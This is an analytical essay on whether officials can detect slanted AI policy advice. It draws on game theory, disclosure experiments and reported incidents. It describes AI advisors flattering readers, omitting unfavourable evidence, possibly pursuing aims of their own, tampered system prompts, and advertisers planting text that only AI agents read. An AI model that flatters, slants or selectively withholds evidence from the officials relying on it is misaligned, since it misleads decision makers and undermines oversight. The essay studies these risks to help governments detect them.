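# Can Governments Detect Strategic Slant in the AI Advice They Rely On?

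## What slanted advice is and how AI advice reaches officials

Governments depend on advisors who know more than they do, and some of those advisors have interests of their own. Officials now give some of this advisory work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which they use to summarise evidence, compare options and draft recommendations. The official who reads the result normally cannot see how the developer trained the model or read the system prompt, the standing instructions written by the deployer (the company or office that put the model into a product).

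An official in a business ministry might have to decide by Friday whether to extend a subsidy for battery factories for another three years. Within a minute of being asked, the department's AI system produces a four-page memo recommending an extension. The job figures are right, the sources exist, and a paragraph on risks covers the cost to the budget. But the memo omits two evaluations that found most of the factories would have opened without the money. It would read the same whether the model missed those evaluations, gave them little weight for defensible reasons, or left them out because the firm supplying the system has a client who receives the subsidy.

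Slant is a systematic tilt of advice in one direction that serves an aim other than the decision maker's. The decision maker is whoever receives the advice and chooses the action. Random error has no consistent direction, so a model that misreads budget tables will make some subsidies look too good and others too bad. Honest disagreement is harder to separate from slant. Two economists with the same evidence and goals can still differ on the battery factories, and an AI model will also favour one option on such a question. That preference is the model's lean, which can exist even if nobody wanted it.

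Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, slants advice toward what the reader already seems to believe. It changes with the reader, whereas a slant toward the battery industry stays the same for everyone. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives an example from German politics. One prompt gave a model two emails to answer about the same parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. One came from the office of a Social Democrat worried about market concentration, the other from the office of the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz, worried about compliance costs. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model wrote to the first that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to the second that it favoured caution, with "medium" confidence each time. The emails differed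 in both worry and sender, and the prompt included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the test does not show which of these caused the difference. Similar prompts produced no reversal. Still, an official who saw only one of the two replies could not have known about the other.

### Where slant can enter

The best-documented source of slant in AI advice is unintended bias in the models. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests the diplomatic preferences of language models. According to *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, a summary from CSIS, the Washington think tank behind the work, some models (Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5, Qwen2) tended to choose escalation where others (Claude, GPT, Mistral) chose to lower the intensity of a conflict. All eight models recommended more escalation to the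 United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The models are now old, so their rankings matter little. But a foreign ministry that chose one of the more escalatory models for its price would probably not have known about its bias. Even an unintended bias may benefit someone, who would then have little reason to report it.

CSIS says the differences probably come from training data and fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model answers. Developers control both, so they can also create such differences deliberately. Chinese law requires some of this shaping. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots have had to uphold "core socialist values" in what their systems generate. Deliberate political shaping therefore exists, but the idea that a developer would covertly slant a model to win policy decisions from a client government is so far conjecture.

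One incident involved both hidden instructions and tampering. In May 2025 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, acknowledged that someone had changed its system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. People noticed because Grok brought the topic up in unrelated conversations. An instruction that applied only to questions about battery subsidies would have been much harder to notice.

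Payment by a third party is a newer source of slant. In June 2026 TIME magazine began converting its web pages into a plain format for AI agents, programs that read pages on a user's behalf, and selling advertisements to go with it. MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* describes the aim as shaping what AI assistants tell people about brands. TIME labels the advertisements as sponsored, though no policy yet requires it to, according to Digiday. Another firm, Oasy, inserts advertisers' messages that the AI reads but the human visitor cannot see, Fast Company Middle East reports. Jonah Goodhart, co-founder of TIME's advertising partner Mobian, says in *Can You Advertise to ChatGPT?* that the attraction is that an advertisement that sways ChatGPT might reach all its users rather than one person. The effect of these advertisements on answers is uncertain, and Digiday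 reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, has already blocked TIME's from influencing its agents. Any claim that such material has tilted a government briefing is conjecture.

A model in government use might slant its advice toward an aim of its own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a milder route to a similar end. World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* recounts that his biggest worry was that models might "accidentally take over the world" without any malevolence, because presidents and others in authority had come to rely on them too heavily to decide without them. Such dependence requires no hidden aim, but it would make any slant that did exist matter more.

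### What governments were doing in 2026

Ministers' answers to parliamentary questions give a fairly clear official picture of AI use in the UK government. In an answer on 8 June 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026), Ian Murray, a minister in the science department, described the AI Knowledge Hub, a government collection of prompts and use cases that opened in May 2025. It includes guidance on drafting ministerial submissions, the papers in which civil servants advise ministers. Murray said officials must read the draft, check that it is accurate and relevant, and verify the sources, all checks that the battery memo would pass.

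Other departments gave similar accounts. In May, the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds said that drafters of legislation use AI mostly to check and critique their texts (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). The business department, which would handle a question like the battery subsidy, gives ministers and officials Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house tool called DBT Assist (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, 2026). The Home Office bars consumer chatbots from official business unless a department has approved them (Parallel Parliament, *Home Office*, 2026).

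Officials use AI more loosely than the rules allow, but less than the rhetoric suggests. Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, cites a government staff survey in which about 26% of civil servants said AI saved them more than an hour a week. In a trade union's survey of more than 2,000 managers, nearly two in three had used AI, and nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administration. A senior official speaking under a pseudonym told Bowie that many colleagues use ChatGPT on their own phones. Where AI is used in routine decisions, checking can be minimal. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the campaign group Open Rights Group found in October 2026 that the Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, and that its experts had checked 0.3% of the case summaries generated between April and July.

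Examples from Germany show how little the public may be able to see of senior politicians' AI use. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular. He gives the chatbot loose thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had used no chatbots in his role as minister. Marsh finds it hard to see how a digital minister's thinking about his work could fall outside that role. Merz, now chancellor, has described trying an AI tool, which he did not name, on a pension bill and being astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording".

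British ministers' prompts have become public once, when New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. One asked why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a newspaper published photographs, reportedly taken by a fellow train passenger, of an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham using ChatGPT on a speech, and that Downing Street said the aide had only sought feedback on a finished draft. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson volunteered in a 2025 newspaper interview that he consults such tools, as Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese* (2025) reports. Hosford (2026) reports in *Government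 departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish civil servants may use some AI tools but may not generate answers to members of parliament with them.

The US administration has signed agreements with technology companies that let federal agencies buy AI tools at a discount. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares these agreements with the "free" security upgrades that Microsoft offered the government earlier in the decade. Observers also worked out a formula that reproduced the US tariffs of April 2025 and noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. Marsh, who retells the episode, concedes that nobody can prove a connection between the tariffs and AI advice.

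Keren Yarhi-Milo, dean of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, has a different worry. She writes in TIME's *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor* (2026) that such tools may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them. This could happen over rounds of prompting like Wildberger's four or five, because each new prompt builds on an answer that already built on the minister's own words. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue similarly in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI amplifies decision makers' existing blind spots in a crisis. Yarhi-Milo believes that one person carries the weight of the decision and, as quoted by Columbia SIPA, that "the tools we build should never let a president forget it". Repeating a leader's assumptions is flattery, not slant, but it makes slant harder to notice because leaders have little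 reason to scrutinize advice that agrees with them. The version of Yarhi-Milo's article that TIME serves to AI agents also contains promotional questions and answers about the Project Management Institute, a professional body.

### What it means to detect slant

"Detection" covers three tasks. An official might spot slant in a single memo without any other evidence. An auditor might show that many memos, taken together, favor one side more often than honest advice would. Or an official might correct for possible slant by giving the advice less weight, without proving that anyone slanted it.

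Suppose the battery subsidy either works or does not. Game theorists call this fact the state, and the advisor knows it better than the official does. The official's belief before receiving advice is called the prior. Here the prior is a 50% chance that the subsidy works, and the official will extend it only if that chance reaches 70%. An honest but fallible advisor writes a memo recommending extension in 80% of cases where the subsidy works and 20% of cases where it does not. The official can use Bayes's rule to update the prior after reading the memo. The subsidy works and the memo favours it in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all cases, while the subsidy fails and the memo still favours it in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. The memo is therefore favourable in 50% of all cases, and the subsidy works in four-fifths of those. A favourable memo raises the official's belief to 80%, so the official extends the subsidy.

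Now let the advisor slant toward extension, recommending it in 95% of the cases where a subsidy works and 60% of those where it does not. The same memo lifts the belief only to 61%. An official unsure which advisor wrote it lands in between:

| Official's view of the advisor | Chance the subsidy works after "extend" | Chance after "do not extend" |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 80% | 20% |
| 10% chance of slant | 77% | 20% |
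| 50% chance of slant | 69% | 17% |
| Certainly slanted | 61% | 11% |

When the odds of slant are even, the figure falls just short of the 70% mark and the official stops extending, even though no slant has been proved. This is correction, and it works here because the official knows which way a slant would point. The right-hand column shows that advice against an advisor's known tilt deserves extra weight. Language models that grade evidence for officials can get this backwards and treat an unlikely source as a reason for doubt. In one of Marsh's tests, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to a university economics institute, but at 0.58 when the prompt credited it to a Swiss foundation that campaigns against nuclear power.

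A single memo is weak evidence of whether the advisor is slanted. The honest advisor recommends extension half the time and the slanted one about 78% of the time, so one memo recommending extension raises the probability that the advisor is slanted from 10% to only 15%. The battery memo contains no mistakes for a closer reading to catch, and the official could notice the missing evaluations only with the knowledge that the memo was meant to supply.

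A larger set of memos can provide stronger evidence. If 16 of 20 memos on unrelated subsidies recommend extension, the estimated probability that the advisor is slanted rises from 10% to about 83%, assuming that half of all subsidies deserve to continue. If four in five deserve to continue, the same memos leave the probability at about 12%, because an honest advisor would also have favoured extending most of the subsidies. An auditor therefore needs a benchmark for honest advice, and people who disagree about subsidies will disagree about the benchmark. The auditor also needs twenty comparable memos from the same system, and systems can be short-lived. Redbox, an in-house chatbot for British officials, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, but by October the government was winding it down. A conditional slant, such as one that appears only on questions about batteries, might affect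 only one of the twenty memos.

All these figures treat the advisor's habits as fixed. A party that wants the subsidy would choose those habits with the official's reaction in mind. If the official extends the subsidy after every favourable memo, that party does best to make every memo favourable. But then a favourable memo leaves the official's belief at 50%, and the official does better to ignore it. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither the advisor nor the decision maker gains by changing its own strategy, given the other's. Constant praise and an official who ignores it form an equilibrium, but the advice is worthless. This reasoning applies even if the model itself plans nothing, because a developer, deployer or advertiser who sees how officials respond can adjust the training, the instructions or the pages that the model reads. Whether a better equilibrium exists depends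 on how much the interests behind the advice differ from the official's.

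## How a known bias limits what advice can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an advisor can tell a decision maker when both know exactly how far apart their interests are. They measure that difference with one number, the bias b, which is the distance between the action the advisor wants and the action the decision maker would choose with full information. The assumption that both sides know b favors the decision maker, since an official using an AI system will rarely know which way its advice is slanted, let alone by how much. Even an official who knew b would learn less than the advisor knows.

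Suppose the official now has to decide how much to spend on battery factories. The right amount (the state) lies between zero and €100 million, and before hearing any advice the official considers every amount in that range equally likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is €100 million, the official wants the actual spending (the action) to equal the state. The advisor knows the state and wants the action to equal the state plus b, so with b = 0.04 the advisor always wants €4 million more than the right amount. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual spending and the spending it wants, so a miss of €20 million is four times as bad as a miss of €10 million. The advisor's message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it carries no penalty and the official cannot check it before deciding.

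### Why the official cannot trust an exact figure

Consider an advisor who knows that the right amount is €40 million but wants the official to spend €4 million more. If the official believes every figure, the advisor will report €44 million. An official who knows the bias can subtract €4 million, but an advisor who expects this does better to report €48 million, and then the official should subtract €8 million. The reports keep rising until they bunch at the top of the scale, where the official can no longer use them to tell one case from another.

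Whatever the wording, if each state has its own message, an advisor who sees €40 million gains by sending the message for €44 million. So no equilibrium reveals the state exactly, however small the bias.

### Advice in intervals

Rough advice can survive where exact advice fails. If the only possible messages are "small programme" and "large programme", exaggerating moves spending by tens of millions, and an advisor who wants just €4 million extra may prefer the truth. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium takes this form. The range splits into intervals, and the message tells the official only which interval contains the state. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired without changing the theorem.)

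The boundaries between intervals follow from one condition. Let one interval run from t₀ to t₁ and the next from t₁ to t₂. After hearing which interval applies, the official picks its midpoint, because every amount inside it is equally likely. Now take an advisor who sees a state exactly on the boundary t₁. This advisor must be indifferent between the two messages. If the upper one were better, it would also be better for states slightly below t₁, and the boundary would be in the wrong place. The advisor's ideal action is t₁ + b, so indifference requires that it lie halfway between the two midpoints:

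t₁ + b = ½ × [(t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1, which limits the number of intervals.

With b = 0.04, four intervals give 0.96 and five give 1.6, so four is the most the advisor can convey. The first interval has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and the others have lengths 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. In money:

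| The right amount lies between | The official spends |
|---|---|
| €0 and €1 million | €0.5 million |
| €1 million and €18 million | €9.5 million |
| €18 million and €51 million | €34.5 million |
| €51 million and €100 million | €75.5 million |

At the €18 million boundary, for example, the advisor would like €22 million, which is exactly halfway between €9.5 million and €34.5 million.

The average squared error inside an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The official's expected loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over the four intervals, which is 0.0132. The loss would be 1/12, or 0.0833, with no advice and zero with full information. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about €11.5 million with this advice and about €29 million without it. The typical error with advice is almost three times the advisor's €4 million bias.

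The midpoint of each interval is right on average, so this error doesn't lead a rational official who knows the bias to overspend on battery factories in the long run. The official just learns less from the advice. The advisor is also worse off. Its expected loss is 0.0148, but that loss would fall to 0.0016 if the advisor could commit to exact, honest reports.

Checking facts can miss slant, because every message in this equilibrium can be true. The bias instead makes the advice vague, especially when it favours high spending. Advice against the advisor's interest is more precise and more credible. But vagueness is poor evidence of bias, since an honest advisor who knows little will also be vague.

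The four-interval equilibrium is also the best case. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, note that the same bias allows equilibria with fewer intervals, including one in which the official ignores everything the advisor says. Before the advisor learns the state, both sides prefer the most detailed equilibrium, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will reach it. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible, and the advice conveys no information.

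### Handing over the decision

An official who knows that the bias is small can instead let the advisor decide. The advisor then uses everything it knows and overspends by b every time. The official's loss is b², or 0.0016 when b = 0.04, which is about an eighth of the loss when the official decides based on advice.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a decision maker does better to delegate than to ask for advice so long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision maker's uncertainty. In the battery example the comparison runs as follows:

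| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Loss with advice | Loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |

Delegating the decision gives a smaller loss than taking advice whenever advice conveys any information. With N intervals, the loss from advice is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Advice conveys information only when N is 2 or more, and the second term is then at least b², which is the loss from delegation.

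The last row is why I would not read this as a case for letting AI systems set subsidies.

A rational official can ignore bad advice, so the expected loss with advice never exceeds 0.0833, the loss from deciding without it. Delegation has no such limit, and with a bias of 0.5 its loss is three times as large as the loss without advice. Even a one-in-ten chance that the bias is 0.5 rather than 0.04 raises the expected loss from delegation to 0.0264, twice the loss from advice when the official knows that the bias is 0.04. An official who delegates therefore needs to know that the bias is small, and with an AI system this is usually uncertain.

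Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A likely reason is that an agent shades its proposals to get past the veto, so some information is again lost. This is a problem for governments, whose usual safeguard is an official who approves or rejects what the system proposes. But an official who doubts that the bias is small still has good reason to keep the veto.

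The case for delegation also weakens if the advisor chooses what to find out, as the expert does in Deimen and Szalay (2017). An expert who gets to make the decision learns whatever identifies its own favourite action. If the expert only advises, the decision maker discounts advice based on such information. In some settings, this pushes the expert to learn things that are equally useful to both, and advice then works better than delegation. An AI system that decides which evaluations of battery subsidies to search for is in a similar position, at least if its developer trains it on how officials respond.

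In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) tested a middle course between keeping a decision and fully delegating it. In their laboratory experiment, a manager needed one of three projects carried out, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's favourite did the reverse, and a compromise paid each of them 80. The manager could decide after hearing from the worker or let the worker choose, and could rule out some projects before delegating. A spending ceiling on an AI system would limit its choices in much the same way.

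Managers who delegated ruled out more projects when conflict was more likely, as theory predicts. Managers' choice between listening to advice and delegating showed no clear relationship with the likelihood of conflict. Workers giving advice almost always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's, and distorted it when they did not. Because this slant was conditional, a manager could not have detected it from truthful messages about the three situations where interests agreed.

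### When the official has information too

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) shows that becoming better informed can backfire as a defence against a biased advisor, because the advisor may respond by revealing less.

In her example the state is 0, ½ or 1, each equally likely, and the expert wants an action ⅓ higher than the state. A decision maker with no information of her own can learn whether the state is 0, but the expert sends the same message for ½ and 1, and she responds to it with their average, ¾. An expert who sees 0 wants an action of ⅓ and tells the truth, because the resulting action of 0 is closer to ⅓ than ¾ is. The decision maker's expected loss is 1/24, about 0.042.

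Now the decision maker also has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. An expert who sees 0 knows that the decision maker's signal will probably be 0 too, and that it will lower her action even if she believes the lie. Claiming a higher state now leads to an action of ½ with probability 0.7 and 0.65 with probability 0.3. Both are closer to the expert's preferred ⅓ than ¾ was, and the expert's expected loss is about 0.05 from lying, compared with 0.11 from telling the truth. The expert therefore lies, and the decision maker ignores the advice and relies only on her signal. Her expected loss rises to about 0.071.

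The decision maker's own signal has two opposing effects on the expert. It makes exaggeration safer, because it corrects part of the exaggeration. It also makes her reaction harder to predict, which gives a risk-averse expert a reason to send precise messages that reduce the uncertainty. Moreno de Barreda proves that the first effect is stronger when the state can take any value between 0 and 1 and the signal is symmetric around the truth. Under these conditions, the expert reveals nothing if the bias is large enough for a given signal, or if the signal is precise enough for a given bias, although a decision maker with a very precise signal has little need of the expert.

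The decision maker would sometimes gain by promising to stay ignorant, but the promise is hard to keep because more information always helps her once the advice has arrived. Moreno de Barreda reviews related work with more encouraging results. In a 2014 model by Lai, where the decision maker knows only whether the state lies above or below some cutoff, the expert also reveals less, but she still benefits overall. In a 2004 model by Olszewski, the expert cares about seeming honest, and the decision maker's information keeps the expert honest because she can check the advice against it.

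A ministry should not dismiss its battery analysts because of this result. The result depends on an advisor who anticipates what the official knows and adjusts the message accordingly. A model with a fixed lean does not do this, though a deployer who writes its system prompt with a well-informed ministry in mind might. The analysts are also the people most likely to know about the two missing evaluations.

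### People reveal more than theory predicts

In experiments, people with a reason to mislead tell more of the truth than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003; final version 2006) paired students at the University of California, Los Angeles, as senders and receivers. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer that choice was to the secret number. The sender earned most when the choice exceeded the secret number by a bias that both players knew.

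The table gives correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Bias | Secret number and message: predicted | Actual | Message and choice: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

As Crawford and Sobel predicted, less information got through when the bias was larger. But at a bias of 4, where messages should have been worthless, senders still revealed a good deal of information and receivers still relied on it.

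The receivers relied too much on the senders' messages. At that bias they earned 65.8 points a round on average, when they could have expected about 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. Receivers still relied too much on the messages after 31 rounds of practice, even though they saw the secret number after every round, which is much better feedback than a ministry gets on its subsidies. Deference to expertise does not seem to explain this, because the results were much the same when the senders' own information was made less reliable.

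Many players seem to have reasoned only a step or two ahead. Cai and Wang classed two of 32 players as senders who told the truth and eight as senders who added the bias to the secret number, as if the receiver would believe them. A receiver one step ahead of those eight would subtract the bias. Another explanation is that people dislike lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models a sender who incurs a penalty for misreporting, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite his result that such penalties can improve communication.

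Blume and colleagues describe overcommunication as a persistent theme of this research, with senders too truthful and receivers too credulous. In one market experiment they review, sellers could make unchecked claims about the quality of their goods, and buyers often believed them and paid too much. Experience can reduce overcommunication. Cai and Wang note that in another experiment, which ran for 60 rounds and showed players how the whole group had behaved, senders became less candid and receivers less gullible.

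Most of these games allow only a number or a fixed phrase as a message, and that restriction might encourage exaggeration. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested this by letting people write freely. Exaggeration and overcommunication persisted. Free text made outcomes more efficient, but senders gained more than receivers did.

### Language models as biased advisors

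Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, used language models as the advisor. They gave each model the state to six decimal places, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message to the receiver. In some prompts they told the model to maximise its own payoff, in some they stressed honesty, and in others they did neither. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, with 39,569 calls in total.

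With no hint about the theory, the models typically reported the state plus the bias rather than a vague interval. For example, if the state was 0.40 and the bias 0.04, the message was 0.44. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum, and at a bias of zero the models reported the state exactly. Telling a model to maximise its payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference.

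Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much the models' messages revealed on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The messages averaged 0.96 at the smallest bias and 0.82 at the largest, compared with 0.53 and 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. They were thus 1.8 to 4.5 times as informative as the theory allows. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its replies.

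Some of the models could produce the strategic answer when the team told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The four models without extended reasoning never did. At a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5 placed two of its boundaries at 0.1803 and 0.5118, almost exactly the 0.18 and 0.51 in the battery example.

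This may be recall rather than strategy, since the formula is standard and very probably in the training data. As a check, the team gave the models an impossible number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash replied with the true equilibrium in 9–35% of its messages, which suggests it had worked something out. The other models did so in 2% or fewer.

The first analysis of these replies misread them, and audits of AI advice could make the same kind of error. The software read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as the number 0.51. GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages at the smallest bias, but the software scored it as distinguishing only two intervals. The team found the error by scoring the raw text.

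### What a constant exaggeration costs the reader

A reader who knows that an advisor always adds 0.04 can subtract 0.04 and recover the state exactly. The study's receiver, a statistical program, did roughly this by learning what each message implied from past pairs of messages and states. Exaggeration gains the advisor nothing against such a reader. Vagueness would leave the advisor worse off, with a loss of 0.0148 instead of 0.0016, so it is hard to say whether the models were being honest or just using a good strategy against this reader. The authors say the results do not show what models would do when vagueness would benefit the advisor.

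Even an official who took the models' figures at face value would lose only 0.0016, because spending would be €4 million too high every time, the same result as delegation. A fully rational official with a fully strategic advisor loses far more, 0.0132. But the arrangement is not an equilibrium, because a developer who noticed officials subtracting €4 million could train the model to add €8 million.

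Calibration also needs a record of the right answers. The program had the true state for every message it learned from, but a ministry has at best noisy evaluations made later. If each evaluation measured the right amount with a typical error of €20 million, the ministry would need about 100 comparable cases to distinguish a constant exaggeration of €4 million from zero with the usual 95% confidence.

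The game also differs greatly from a policy memo. The team told each model its bias in the prompt, but nobody states a bias that comes from training, and the official may not know its direction. The state in the game was a single number, and so was the typical message. The battery memo is slanted by what it leaves out, so the official can't correct it by subtracting a constant.

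## Slant built from true statements

The battery memo states only true facts but leaves out unfavourable evidence, which economists call selective disclosure. Order and wording can tilt a memo too. Walter Lippmann wrote in 1922 that a newspaper is the result of a series of choices about what to print, where to put it, how much space to give it and what to stress. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people choose which evidence to show, quotes him. An AI system makes the same choices when it drafts a memo.

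Unlike in cheap talk, the official can check whatever the memo cites, so the advisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. In theory, the ability to check makes a very large difference.

### When silence counts as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that an advisor who can hide evidence may still reveal all of it. Economists call the argument unravelling.

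Suppose an outside evaluator has given the battery subsidy a grade of A, B, C or D, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. Each grade is equally likely. The advisor has the evaluation and wants the official to think as highly of the subsidy as possible. It can attach the evaluation to the memo or leave it out. The official knows the advisor has the evaluation.

If the official draws no conclusion from a missing evaluation, the best guess is the average grade, 2.5. An advisor with an A or a B then attaches the evaluation, and an advisor with a C or a D leaves it out. Since only Cs and Ds are now missing, the official should count a missing evaluation as 1.5. An advisor with a C therefore does better by attaching the evaluation and getting a 2. Only Ds are still left out, so an official who sees no evaluation can conclude that the grade was a D.

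So the official learns the grade every time, without catching anyone or passing a disclosure law. The argument holds only if the official knows what information the advisor has and assumes the worst when the advisor leaves any of it out, and both conditions often fail.

### When the official doesn't know what the advisor found

Company managers often withhold earnings forecasts, even when publishing them would not hurt the firm's future earnings. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) proposes that this happens because investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has no forecast, and the manager without one cannot prove it.

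The same doubt changes the battery example. Suppose there is some chance that the advisor never found an evaluation. An official who sees none must then average over advisors with nothing to show and advisors with something to hide:

| Chance that the advisor found no evaluation | Grades the advisor leaves out | What a missing evaluation should count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | D | 1.00 |
| 10% | D | 1.46 |
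| 50% | C and D | 2.17 |
| 90% | C and D | 2.45 |

In the 50% row, for example, the advisor has nothing in half of all cases, where the expected grade is 2.5, and hides a C or a D in another quarter, where the average is 1.5. The weighted average across these silent cases is 2.17, so an advisor with a C, worth 2, does better by staying silent. Once the chance of having nothing passes one in three, advisors hide Cs as well as Ds. This also hurts honest advisors who found nothing, because they get 2.17 instead of 2.5.

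*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* treats this as a general problem of judging witnesses, where the listener is unsure both of the facts and of how much the witness knows about them. Unravelling fails when the listener is unsure how much the witness knows.

The official with the battery memo has this doubt about the two missing evaluations. With a log of the documents the model retrieved, the official could ask why a retrieved evaluation is missing from the memo. But whoever chooses the databases the system searches could also keep the evaluations out of the log.

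### Readers who are too trusting

Even when readers know that the other side has the information, many don't draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player then guessed it. The guesser earned more for accuracy, while the player with the secret earned more for a high guess. Unravelling predicts that silence will mean a 1.

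Players reported high numbers and withheld low ones. When a player withheld a number, many guessers guessed too high. Their stated beliefs were also too optimistic, so carelessness alone does not explain the error. On average, the players who withheld numbers predicted these guesses accurately, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more.

Repeated feedback made guessers more sceptical, but nobody sends a ministry a list of the evaluations that last year's memos left out.

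*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which some senders could disclose one attribute and others could disclose two. Senders with two attributes revealed more unfavourable information because they expected readers to grow suspicious if they disclosed only one, but readers did not grow more suspicious. The battery memo gives accurate job figures and includes a paragraph on budget risks. An official who reads about those risks may likewise not ask what other bad news there was.

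### Six documents out of thousands

An AI system that searches thousands of documents and cites six can fill those citations with favorable evidence, so it has little need to hide unfavorable evidence. Farina and colleagues built their experiment around the difference between concealing evidence and selecting it.

The experiment involved 414 students at Columbia and New York University. Each sender learned whether an urn was red or yellow, with both colours equally likely, and saw some balls drawn from it. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A and 10% were marked D. In the yellow urn, those shares were reversed. The remaining balls in each urn were marked B or C. The sender showed the receiver some of the drawn balls and could not fake a letter. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red, and the sender earned more the higher that number was, whatever the urn's colour.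 Senders could show at most one ball in some versions and three in others. They drew either that same number of balls, ten, or fifty, and the receiver always knew how many had been drawn.

A sender who can show one ball and wants to seem red will show an A if there is one. What that A is worth depends on how many balls the sender had to choose from:

| Balls drawn | Chance of at least one A, red urn | Chance of at least one A, yellow urn | Chance of red after an A |
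|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 50% |

With fifty balls, the A is genuine, but the receiver learns nothing from it. The same arithmetic applies to citations. If a search returns 3,000 documents and only one in a hundred favours the battery subsidy, the system still has thirty to choose from. An official who follows the British guidance and verifies all six sources will find that they exist and support the memo.

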